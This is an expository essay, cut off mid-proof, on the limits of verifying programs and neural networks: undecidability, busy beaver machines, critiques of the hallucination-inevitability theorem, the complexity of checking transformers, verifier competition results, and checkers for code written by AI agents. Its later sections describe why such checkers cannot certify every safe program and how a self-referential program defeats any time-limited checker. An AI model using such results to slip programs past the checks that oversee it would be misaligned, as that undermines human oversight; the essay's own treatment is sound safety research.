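A problem can be undecidable even when the program is fixed. A universal Turing machine has fixed rules, but no algorithm can decide for every starting tape whether the machine halts, because the tape can hold any program and its input.

The universal machine can be tiny. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, mention one with two states and three symbols, and so only six rules. They explain that such machines can be this small because their programs must be in an extremely complicated format, which moves most of the complexity from the machine to its input. The same can happen with a language model whose prompt contains the program, such as Qiu and colleagues' idealised transformer.

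Most fixed programs are not universal. If a program halts on every input, we can find out what it does on a given input by running it. A deployed model with a maximum output length is such a program.

A universal machine will write the launch code if its input is a program that does so. This is enough to show that the machine lacks the property "never writes the launch code", so undecidability is no obstacle to answering that question. But undecidability does rule out a perfect filter that lets through all the harmless inputs and blocks all the others.

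### True claims without a proof

If nothing varies, the question is decidable, but only in a trivial sense that helps nobody.

For example, Yedidia built a Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has a counterexample. The machine has 5,372 states, according to Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. At the time, nobody knew whether it would halt. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the hypothesis, so the machine runs forever. The proof is 17.4 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). A program that prints "runs forever" was always a correct decision procedure for this machine, but nobody had proved it correct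 until November. For a single system, the useful question is therefore whether a proof exists and whether anyone can find it.

Sometimes a program runs forever but the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. Most of modern mathematics rests on axioms for set theory called ZFC. Yedidia and Aaronson describe a machine that derives the consequences of these axioms one after another and halts if it ever derives the contradiction 0 = 1, so it runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent. Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the machine runs forever either. A stronger set of axioms can prove it, but then one has to trust those axioms.

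The machine that Yedidia and Aaronson built has 7,910 states. To keep it small, they had it search for a counterexample to a statement about graphs that, according to the logician Harvey Friedman, implies that ZFC is consistent. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that this machine relies on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof. The same page lists the smaller machines that followed. The record was 748 states by the end of May 2016 and 432 in August 2025. Four new records in October 2026, most set with help from AI models, lowered it to 215.

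This machine starts on a blank tape, so its behaviour is unprovable only because the number of steps is unlimited. An unlimited number of possible inputs can also make behaviour unprovable, even if every run is short. For example, a program could read a string, check whether it is a valid ZFC proof of 0 = 1, and print "contradiction" if it is. This program halts on every input, but if ZFC is consistent, ZFC cannot prove that the program never prints "contradiction".

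### Finite machines always have a proof

If a machine has finitely many states and inputs, a complete record of its runs proves any true safety claim about it. Making that record requires knowing when a run has gone on long enough. For Turing machines, the corresponding limit is the Busy Beaver number BB(k), the largest number of steps that a k-state, two-symbol machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. Researchers have proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, so such a machine with five states that is still running after that many steps will never halt. BB(k) exists for every k, but no algorithm can compute it for all k. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(215).

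For a finite machine, we can calculate a limit on the steps we need to check by counting its possible configurations. On a tape of only 1,000 squares, the 215-state machine has 215 states, 1,000 head positions and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill the squares, or about 2.3 × 10³⁰⁶ configurations in all. Within that many steps, it must halt, repeat a configuration or run off the tape. The record of the run proves which of these happens, and ZFC is more than strong enough to express this proof.

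Nobody could write such a record down, and there may be no proof that is much shorter. If every true claim that a machine with n bits of memory never reaches a forbidden state had a proof of length polynomial in n, NP would equal PSPACE, which most researchers think is false. Short proofs may still exist for particular machines.

### A short proof that covers every run

The usual way to prove a claim about all runs at once is to find an invariant, as with the counter that always stays even. In most programs the invariant is less obvious. Suppose a mail program must never send more messages than its user has approved. The program stores three whole numbers called approved, queued and sent, which all start at 0. It then reads commands forever:

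- On "approve", it adds 1 to approved and 1 to queued.
- On "send", it subtracts 1 from queued and adds 1 to sent, but only if queued is above 0.

The claim is that sent never exceeds approved. This claim is not an invariant that we can verify by itself. If approved and sent were both 3 and queued were 1, the claim would hold, but the next "send" would make it false. The program never gets into that state, but the claim alone does not exclude it. A stronger property does:

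approved = sent + queued, and queued is at least 0

The property is that approved = queued + sent and queued is at least 0. It holds at the start, when all three counts are 0. "Approve" adds 1 to both sides of the equation. "Send" moves 1 from queued to sent, which leaves their sum unchanged. It does this only when queued is at least 1, so queued never becomes negative. Since the property holds at the start and both commands preserve it, it holds after any number of commands, and therefore sent never exceeds approved.

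Finding the stronger property is the difficult part. No method can find a provable invariant for every safe program, since no method can confirm the safety of every safe program.

Engineers have verified some important software. seL4 is a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and access to the hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a compiler that translates C programs into machine code. Leroy proved that the translation preserves the behaviour of every program the compiler accepts, provided that C defines that behaviour. Kang and Kim cite both as examples of verified software.

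CompCert's proof covers infinitely many input programs without contradicting Rice's theorem, because it shows that each compiled program behaves like its source program without working out what either will do. If the source program runs forever, so does the compiled one, and the proof doesn't have to determine whether the source program halts. Leroy and the seL4 team also designed their software with a proof in mind, whereas training doesn't structure a neural network's weights to make proofs easier.

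A proof about a program can still fail to apply to the machine that runs it. If the mail program stores its numbers in eight bits, they go back to 0 after 255. Suppose the user has approved 255 messages and the program has sent them all. One more approval sets approved to 0 while sent is still 255, so the claim is now false. Kang and Kim list four things that a proof of safety takes for granted:

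- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The axioms are consistent.
- The formal definition of safety matches what people mean by it.
- The mathematical model matches the deployed system.

The eight-bit mail program violates the last of these, and the first can fail too. Kang and Kim report that AI testing found errors in Lean's core that could make it accept invalid proofs, and that its developers then fixed the errors. Using several independent checkers reduces this risk. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians did this for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

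### The theorem that hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, known as hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a theorem that no model can avoid them completely. The theorem also covers finite models, so the fact that deployed models are finite does not refute it.

Xu and colleagues treat a model as a program that halts on every input string and returns another string. The ground truth is a function that assigns one correct output to each input. A model hallucinates if its output is wrong for at least one input, however many correct examples it has trained on.

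The proof lists all the models under consideration, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and also lists all the inputs. It then constructs a ground truth that contradicts model 0 on input 0, model 1 on input 1, and so on. With yes-or-no questions, the lists might begin like this:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
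| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

Each model is wrong about at least the input with its own number. If there are enough possible outputs, the ground truth for input i can differ from the outputs of models 0 to i. Model i is then wrong about input i and all of the infinitely many inputs after it. The argument applies to any collection of models that a program can list, such as all models that run in polynomial time or a single model at all stages of its training.

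This proof needs infinitely many inputs, but the model's memory can be finite, since even a finite automaton returns an output for every string. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many, and a model that memorises its training examples will be right about every prompt once it has seen them all, whatever the ground truth is. Seeing every prompt is impossible in practice with a context window of a million tokens, but the argument shows that the theorem does not hold for a fixed maximum length.

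More seriously for the practical conclusion, the proof defines the ground truth after the models, so that every model is wrong about it. For a single model, this ground truth is computable, so some other program gets every answer right. The theorem therefore rules out a training procedure that works for every possible ground truth. It does not show that any model must be wrong about the actual world, where the capital of France is the same whatever a model outputs. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real one, and conclude that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world". But they give no reason to think that the real world contains the ground truth their proof constructs. The same construction would also make a person's errors inevitable if, as Aaronson argued, a finite table could in principle list everything that person would say.

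Some of their other examples avoid this problem because the right answer does not depend on the model. In one, the model must list all 2ⁿ strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, so a model that runs in polynomial time must fail once n is large enough. This is a real limit, but it concerns running time, and the list for n = 10 has only 1,024 entries.

### Tools, abstention and error rates

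*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the theorem to describe hallucination as "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability". It infers that outside aids such as document retrieval and human intervention are indispensable. Xu and colleagues likewise exempt models that use databases or other tools, because these supply information about the ground truth beyond the training examples. But the exemption holds only for tools whose contents depend on the ground truth, such as a database that someone has filled with the right answers. A model and a calculator together form one larger program, and the same construction produces a ground truth that contradicts it. The theorem is therefore not a reason to give models tools, though there are good practical reasons to do so.

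A model can also decline to answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world", which again may not be the actual one. If "I don't know" counts as acceptable for every input, a model that always gives this reply is a counterexample to the theorem, though a useless one. A more useful model could answer from a list of checked facts and otherwise say that it does not know.

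*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem and strengthens it by constructing one ground truth on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. (This ground truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model without errors.) The paper objects that the infinitely many inputs that cause errors can together be very unlikely. Suppose users send input 0 with probability 1/2, input 1 with probability 1/4, input 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong about every input from number 20 on makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million requests.

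They then prove that some training procedure can make the error probability as small as one likes, for any ground truth, if it has enough examples. The examples must all be correct, and they must come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will later receive. The procedure just memorises:

1. It picks a length that inputs rarely exceed.
2. It stores the answer to every example up to that length.
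3. It looks up each new input, and returns an empty string if it finds nothing.

With enough examples, inputs missing from the table are rare, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the chosen length. For an alphabet of 27 characters and inputs of up to 20 characters, the formula from Suzuki and colleagues gives more than 10³⁰ examples. They prove that little improvement is possible without assumptions about the ground truth, and they do not propose training models this way. Their result shows that the inevitability theorem implies no particular error rate, so the theorem can't explain why existing models hallucinate as often as they do. The result does not show that practical training can achieve a low rate.

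Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not account for errors on problems that a model is able to solve, which would include getting a well-documented date wrong. For such errors, a bound on frequency is more informative. They mention a parallel result by Kalai and Vempala, who proved a lower limit on how often a calibrated model hallucinates, even if its training data contain no errors. (A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies.)

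A low error probability gives less assurance when someone is trying to make the model fail. Suzuki and colleagues assume that inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, but an attacker can search for a rare input that triggers an error and send it repeatedly. A safety claim that must hold against attackers therefore has to cover every input they could send.

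## How hard it is to verify a finite transformer

If a transformer has constant weights, fixed precision and a maximum input length, an algorithm can in principle determine whether any input makes it misbehave. Whether the algorithm is practical depends on how fast the amount of computation grows with the size of the transformer and its inputs. Complexity theorists have worked out this growth rate for several classes of transformers.

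In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders that read a whole text and then accept or reject it. They asked how hard it is to determine whether a given encoder accepts at least one input, which is called the satisfiability problem.

Many safety checks include the satisfiability question. Suppose an encoder should accept a file only if a permitted value immediately follows every key. Verifying this means showing that the encoder accepts no input that breaks the rule. For the stricter rule "never accept anything", it means determining whether the encoder accepts any input at all, which is the satisfiability question. A method that could verify every such rule could therefore solve satisfiability, so verification in general is at least as hard.

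Sälzer and colleagues proved five theorems:

| Encoders | Input length | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised, exact numbers | No limit | Undecidable |
| Idealised, log precision | No limit | Undecidable |
| Idealised | At most n tokens | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the question writes n |
| Fixed-width numbers, repeating positional encodings | No limit | In NEXPTIME |
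| Fixed-width numbers, arbitrary positional encodings | No limit | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

The idealised encoders use hard attention that splits its weight equally among tied positions. Their positional encodings contain the position i and the sum of all whole numbers up to i.

### Checking the record of a computation

An encoder that reads its input in a single pass cannot run an arbitrary Turing machine. But its input can contain the complete record of a run, which the encoder then only has to check. The undecidability proof represents this record as a tiling.

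A tiling system has a finite set of tiles and rules for which tiles may be adjacent in a row and which may follow each other in a column. It also has a designated first tile and last tile. Each row of tiles can represent a Turing machine's tape at one moment, with the next row showing the tape one step later. The column rules allow only the changes in the machine's rule table. After i steps, the machine can have changed at most the first i squares, so each row needs only one more tile than the previous one, and the rows form a triangle. A correct triangle that ends in the last tile exists if and only if the machine halts. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every tiling system, whether such a triangle exists.

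The encoder reads the triangle row by row, as one long string of tiles. The tiles have these positions in the string:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 1 | | | |
| Row 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Row 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Row 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

To check the rules, the encoder compares each tile with its right-hand neighbour and with the next tile in its column. For a tile at position k in row i, the next tile in the column is at position k + i + 1. For example, the tile at position 5 is in row 2, so it has to match the tile at position 5 + 2 + 1 = 8.

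The first two of the encoder's four layers compute each tile's row. For the tile at position k, the row number is how many of the sums 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on are at most k − 1. For position 5, these are 1 and 3, so the tile is in row 2. Attention can count them because it divides its weight equally among the qualifying positions, so each one's share is 1 divided by their number. The third layer fetches the neighbouring tiles and checks the rules, and the fourth checks whether any comparison failed.

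The encoder accepts a string if and only if the string is a correct record of a halting run, so it accepts some string if and only if the machine halts. Checking any one string is easy, as with the program that checks whether its input is a valid ZFC proof of 0 = 1. The undecidability comes entirely from having to search infinitely many strings. The problem remains undecidable when the encoder is limited to log precision, because no number in the construction grows faster than a polynomial in the length of the string.

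### Limiting the length of the input

If the input can have at most n tokens, the triangle has a limited number of rows, so the question becomes whether the machine halts within a limited number of steps. An algorithm can answer this by trying every possible tiling. The construction used to prove undecidability now proves that the question is computationally hard. Gödel limited an undecidable problem in the same way when he asked von Neumann about proofs of at most n symbols.

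The complexity depends on how the limit is written. We can check whether an encoder accepts a given string by running the encoder on it, which takes time polynomial in n. We measure complexity relative to the length of the question, which includes the limit. In unary notation, a limit of one million takes a million strokes, so the check takes time polynomial in the length of the question, and the problem is NP-complete. In binary, the same limit takes only 20 digits, so the check takes time exponential in that length, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. Both results describe a search through the same strings, and neither gives the time needed to verify a particular model with a window of a million tokens.

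The NEXPTIME result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm when the limit is written in binary, because NP is provably smaller than NEXPTIME. When the limit is written in unary, such an algorithm is ruled out only if P and NP differ.

Proofs of safety may also be very long. If every safe encoder had a safety proof of polynomial length, every logical formula that can never be true would have a short proof of that fact, which most complexity theorists doubt.

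### Fixed-width numbers and inputs of any length

If the encoder uses fixed-width numbers and its positional encodings repeat, satisfiability is decidable even without a limit on the input. Sälzer and colleagues show that an encoder of this kind that accepts anything also accepts a string below a certain length:

1. Divide a very long accepted string into blocks as long as the period of the positional encodings.
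2. As blocks are added one by one, the attention weights and outputs can take only finitely many combinations of values, so some combination must occur twice.
3. Remove the blocks between the two occurrences. The later tokens keep the same positional encodings, and the encoder still accepts.

Repeating this gives a string of at most exponential length. The bound is 2 to the power of s⁶ blocks, where s is the sum of the numbers of symbols, layers, attention heads per layer, entries per vector, positions in a period and bits per number. Even for a toy encoder with 26 symbols, two layers, one head, eight entries per vector, a period of ten and 8-bit numbers, s is 55 and the bound has more than eight billion digits. The shortest string may be far shorter, but the proof does not guarantee that.

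The hardness result for fixed-width numbers needs positional encodings that do not repeat too soon, because the encoder must reject strings longer than the intended triangle. The period counts towards the encoder's size, so repeating encodings would make the encoder exponentially large. The proof instead uses a position number that stops at its maximum, which needs only about 6 log₂ n bits for a triangle of n rows. The proof therefore leaves open whether encoders with repeating encodings are equally hard to verify.

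These encoders also form a scaling family, since larger triangles need longer numbers. With 16 bits, the construction works only for triangles of five or six rows. It therefore does not show that verification is hard for encoders that all use 16-bit numbers.

### Counting to a doubly exponential number

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, proved that verification is even harder for a different kind of fixed-precision transformer. These transformers have no positional encodings. Each attention head puts all its weight on one position, and a head can be limited to earlier positions. If several positions tie, the head uses either the first or the last, depending on its design.

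Their construction makes the input number its own parts. With four-bit numbers, an accepted string looks like this, where each letter stands for a tile:

0000a#0001b#0010c# … #1111b#

At each # sign, an attention head attends to the previous # sign, and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. With N-bit numbers, the string must contain 2^N blocks, but the network's size grows only polynomially with N.

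After the highest number, the count returns to zero and a new row of tiles begins. To compare a tile with the one in the same column of the previous row, a head looks for the nearest earlier block with the same number. The rows can therefore record the run of a Turing machine whose tape has exponentially many squares, and the number of rows is unlimited. One such machine simply counts in binary with 2^N digits, from all zeros to all ones. The shortest string that the transformer accepts must record at least 2^(2^N) steps:

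| N | Digits of the machine's counter | Steps in the record, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

If a finite automaton accepts at least one string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the automaton has states. An automaton equivalent to the transformer for N = 10 would therefore need more than 10³⁰⁸ states. An equivalent recurrent network with fixed precision would have to be exponentially larger than the transformer.

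Because such a small network can describe such a large computation, verifying it can take a huge amount of memory. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that determining whether such a transformer accepts no strings is EXPSPACE-complete, as is determining whether two of them accept exactly the same strings. An engineer would face the second problem when checking that a compressed model still behaves like the original. Since PSPACE is provably smaller than EXPSPACE, no algorithm can solve either problem with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if every head attends only to earlier positions, as in a decoder.

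This result is compatible with the NEXPTIME bound of Sälzer and colleagues, even though most researchers believe that NEXPTIME is smaller than EXPSPACE, because the two theorems are about different transformers. In the encoders with the NEXPTIME bound, every position attends to the whole text and tied positions share the weight, so only the repeating positional encodings distinguish copies of the same token. The transformers of Bergsträßer and colleagues can find the nearest earlier match at any distance, which is why the shortest string they accept can be doubly exponential in length.

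The two papers also measure size differently. Sälzer and colleagues count the period of the positional encodings as part of the encoder's size, so an encoder that distinguishes many positions counts as large. Bergsträßer and colleagues use the length of the network's shortest binary description, and the ability to look back adds almost nothing to that length.

Today's language models fit neither class. They attend only to earlier positions, like the transformers that Bergsträßer and colleagues consider, but they use softmax. Li and Cotterell showed that a fixed-precision softmax transformer without positional encodings cannot single out the nearest earlier position, which the construction has to do at every step. Hard-attention transformers that attend only to earlier positions and break ties by choosing the first tied position are limited in the same way, and Bergsträßer and colleagues proved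 that the problem is in NEXPTIME for them. They left the fixed-precision softmax case to future work. They report that Sälzer and other researchers have proved that, with unlimited precision, verification is undecidable for softmax transformers too.

A context window also excludes the most extreme examples. The shortest accepted string for N = 5 would not fit in a window of one million tokens, so a model with that window would accept nothing and the answer would be trivial. The bounded problem is still NP-hard for sufficiently expressive transformers, but it does not involve the doubly exponential strings.

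### Networks without attention

Feedforward networks take a fixed number of inputs, so the length of a text does not matter. The usual verification problem is to decide whether some input that meets given linear constraints, such as "the first input is between 0 and 1", produces an output that meets other given linear constraints. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, presented a solver for this problem and tested it on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that warns aircraft of possible collisions. They also claimed that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange gave the full proof in 2021, according to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026).

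The problem is in NP because each unit either passes its value on or replaces a negative value with zero. Once we know which of these each unit does, the whole network is a linear function, and a standard method quickly determines whether any input meets the constraints. A list of the units' states is therefore the certificate. But k units can have up to 2^k combinations of states.

To prove hardness, one builds a logical formula out of units. Let 1 stand for true, 0 for false and relu(v) for the larger of v and 0:

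- "Not x" is 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" is relu(x + y + z) − relu(x + y + z − 1), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 otherwise.
- "All m clauses are true" is relu(the sum of the clauses − (m − 1)), which is 1 only if every clause is 1.

Extra units reject inputs other than 0 and 1, so some input makes the network output 1 if and only if the formula can be true. Alsmann and colleagues point out that the weights need only simple values such as 0, 1/2 and 1, so the proof also works for quantised networks.

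Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, argued that quantised networks are harder to verify. They proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard if the specification can refer to individual bits. Alsmann and colleagues object that readers have misunderstood this result, and prove that the problem stays NP-complete for a network that is already quantised, even with specifications about bits. PSPACE-hardness also requires the input to be a network with exact fractions and a separate number, written in binary, for how many bits to round them to. The number one million takes only 20 binary digits to write, but rounding to a million bits gives every number in the network a million bits. This does not happen on a chip with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so the result gives no reason to think that ordinary quantisation makes verification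 harder.

### Is there a finite version of Rice's theorem?

The hardness results so far each concern one kind of question, whereas Rice's theorem covers every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. A literal finite version of the theorem, in which every such property is hard to determine, would be false. For example, some Boolean circuits output 1 when all inputs are 0 and others don't, but running a circuit once on that input is enough to find out.

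In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker version that allows for such cases. They conjectured that if an algorithm can efficiently determine a semantic property by reading a circuit's description, another can efficiently determine it just by running the circuit on inputs of its choice.

Proving this conjecture would also prove that P and NP differ. A circuit with n inputs might output 1 for only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and someone who can only run the circuit may need to try nearly all of them. If P equalled NP, someone who could read the circuit's description could quickly determine whether such an input exists, and the conjecture would be false. Since P versus NP is still open, nobody has proved the conjecture. Refuting it may also be difficult. In 2017 Russell Impagliazzo and colleagues showed that a broad class of counterexamples would give unexpectedly efficient methods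 for determining whether a circuit ever outputs 1.

The corresponding claim about special families of circuits is probably false. Barak and colleagues constructed a family in which each function has a hidden bit that one can quickly find by reading any circuit that computes the function, but not by only running the circuit. Like most of cryptography, their construction assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Trained networks are also a special family, so reading a trained model's weights might reveal facts about its behaviour that testing could not, even if the conjecture about all circuits is true.

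### What verifiers can do now

Researchers compare verifiers at a yearly competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In each task, the verifier gets a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove that the network has the property or find a counterexample. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

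The best tools calculate bounds on the values each unit can take, and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Suppose a network computes relu(x) + relu(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that the result never exceeds 1. Each term is between 0 and 1, so the first bound on the sum is only 2. Splitting at x = 0 completes the proof, because in each case one term is 0 and the other is at most 1. A large network may require exponentially many cases, but often the bounds show whether the inputs to most units are positive or negative, so those units need no splitting.

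The top-ranked tool, α,β-CROWN, solved these shares of some of the tasks:

| Network's purpose | Parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| Database and video-streaming functions | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
| Sorting images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

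The aircraft tasks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds each.

These results are impressive for NP-hard problems, but most of the properties are narrow. A typical image task is to determine whether any tiny change to the pixels of one picture can change its label. The image generators have only five inputs, so the set of inputs to cover is much simpler than one would expect from the size of the network. For the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, some tasks allow changes to just one pixel.

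The competition includes only small transformers. Two image classifiers have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. Their designers reduced the number of layers and heads because transformers are difficult to verify. Bergsträßer and colleagues think existing verifiers still largely cannot handle transformers.

One set of tasks concerns language, including recognising questions such as "are you a robot?". A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies it. The verifier checks that this small network gives the right answer throughout a region of values that contains the known paraphrases of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, which might map a new paraphrase to a point outside the region.

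A verifier can also be wrong when it reports that a property is proved. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the network rounds its calculations, so an input close to a decision boundary can get a different label on a real chip. The organisers now check every reported counterexample with one fixed implementation, but they acknowledge that another might give a different result in borderline cases. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN had one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The organisers would eventually like to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

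Researchers can prove statements about how a very small transformer behaves on all possible inputs. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to return the largest of several numbers, and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which for four numbers from 0 to 63 means about 17 million runs. They also found much shorter proofs by working out how the weights perform the task, though these usually guaranteed a lower accuracy. Trying every input quickly becomes impractical as the input gets longer, so larger models would need shorter proofs like these.

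### Hard classes and individual models

The networks in the hardness proofs are built by hand to check tilings or logical formulas. The theorems do not show that training produces such networks, and some restricted classes of networks are much easier to verify. For example, specialised algorithms can quickly verify networks with a particular two-level structure. The competition includes such networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode large counters, because their hardness proof relies on encoding such counters.

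How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its weights are arranged. One set of competition tasks comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It adds uncertainty about which units are active, so a verifier has to consider more cases. Two models with identical behaviour can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

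Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this does not remove the difficulty. One image classifier trained for this purpose, described by Ladner and colleagues, labelled 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label was correct and would stay the same if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. It left 6.6 per cent undecided after 1,000 seconds per image. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4 per cent correctly, but the undecided share rose to 14.3 per cent.

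The hardness theorems apply to verifiers that are both sound and complete for a whole class of networks. Sälzer and colleagues note that existing verification methods for transformers are not complete, so the theorems do not directly limit them. A sound verifier that returns "unknown" for most transformers may still be able to prove that the one somebody wants to deploy is safe.

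## Programs written by AI agents

AI agents that write software also run it, so keeping an agent safe may require checking its programs as well as its network. Suppose a checker examines each program and decides whether to let it run. If the agent writes in Python, or in any other language that can express every computation, the checker has to handle arbitrary programs, which is the case that the theorems of Turing and Rice cover. The network's finite size doesn't help, because the program runs outside the network and may use far more memory and time than the network used to write it.

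A model with a maximum output length can write only finitely many programs, so a table of right answers exists, but nobody knows how to fill it in. One Turing machine with 215 states, which takes only about 4,300 bits to write down, runs forever, although ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that it does. Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no algorithm can produce the right table for every maximum length.

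Pérez-Acle's checker knows the rule it has to apply, can read the code and can run it for as long as it likes. The paper considers three rules:

- Safety: the program never performs a certain forbidden operation.
- Confidentiality: the program publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1.
- Response: the program eventually gives a valid answer to every input.

### What a finite record can confirm

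For each rule, we can ask for a method that confirms every program that breaks it, or every program that obeys it, and never confirms any other. The method may run forever on the others. Pérez-Acle proves that only one of the six possible methods exists:

| Rule | Can a method confirm every violation? | Can a method confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
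| Response | No | No |

To confirm a safety violation, we run the program until it performs the forbidden operation. The five negative results all follow from the fact that no method can confirm, for every machine M and input w, that M never halts on w. For safety, the proof works as it did for the launch code, because a program that runs M on w and then performs the forbidden operation is safe if and only if M never halts. The other four cases use these programs:

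| Program | If M halts on w | If M never halts on w |
|---|---|---|
| Runs M on w, then publishes the secret bit | Leaks the secret | Confidential |
| Publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but first runs M on w if the secret is 1 | Confidential | Leaks the secret |
| On input n, runs M on w for n steps, then loops forever if M has halted and answers 0 if not | Fails to answer large n | Answers every input |
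| On every input, runs M on w, then answers 0 | Answers every input | Answers nothing |

The second program shows why even leaks can be impossible to confirm. One run has published a 0, and the other has published nothing yet but may still publish the same 0. This assumes that the observer ignores timing. If a delay also counts as a leak, the rule is different and needs its own analysis.

Pérez-Acle also proves a general criterion for rules about visible behaviour. A method can confirm all the programs on one side of such a rule only if, for each of them, some finite record of events establishes which side it is on, whatever the program does later. "Has performed the forbidden operation" meets this condition, but "will never perform it" does not, because the next step may change the answer. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people who write rules to require a visible act, such as publishing a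 signed statement before doing anything else, because a finite run can confirm that a program did it. This advice is sensible where it applies, but many of the things people want from a safe program are prohibitions, and turning a prohibition into a required act changes what it protects against.

### The Goldbach program

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true.

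Goldbach's conjecture is still open. Researchers have checked it by computer up to 4 × 10¹⁸, which was still the record in 2026 according to *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026). 新智元's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Primes qualify, but so does 8 (2 × 2 × 2), so this proof does not settle whether the program is safe.

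Testing also does not settle whether the program will ever perform the forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle ran it for up to a million steps, which covered the even numbers up to 2,000,004, and it passed every time. A control program, written to perform the operation if it found a counterexample to "every square is below one million", failed at step 1,001.

The Goldbach program is a single program, so its safety is not an undecidable question, and someone may yet prove the conjecture. The example shows that a dozen readable lines can be as hard to judge as a famous open problem. But a checker doesn't have to judge them. An agent with ordinary work to do has no need for such a program, so the checker can refuse it.

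### Why a time limit does not make checking fast

A limit on running time can make a hard case easy. If the Goldbach program tests a billion even numbers per second and must stop after a day, it reaches about 1.7 × 10¹⁴, well within the range already checked, so it is safe. More generally, any of the three rules becomes decidable if it concerns only the first T steps (and, for response, a fixed number of inputs), because the checker can run the program for T steps and see whether it breaks the rule.

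A checker that reads the code might hope to find the answer sooner. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can do this for every program and still always be right. The proof adds a clock to the argument for the halting problem. Given any checker, we write a program d that contains the checker's code and can reproduce its own text. It works as follows:

1. It runs the checker on d itself, with the limit T.
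2. If the verdict is "allowed", it performs the forbidden operation.
3. If the verdict is "forbidden", it stops without performing it.

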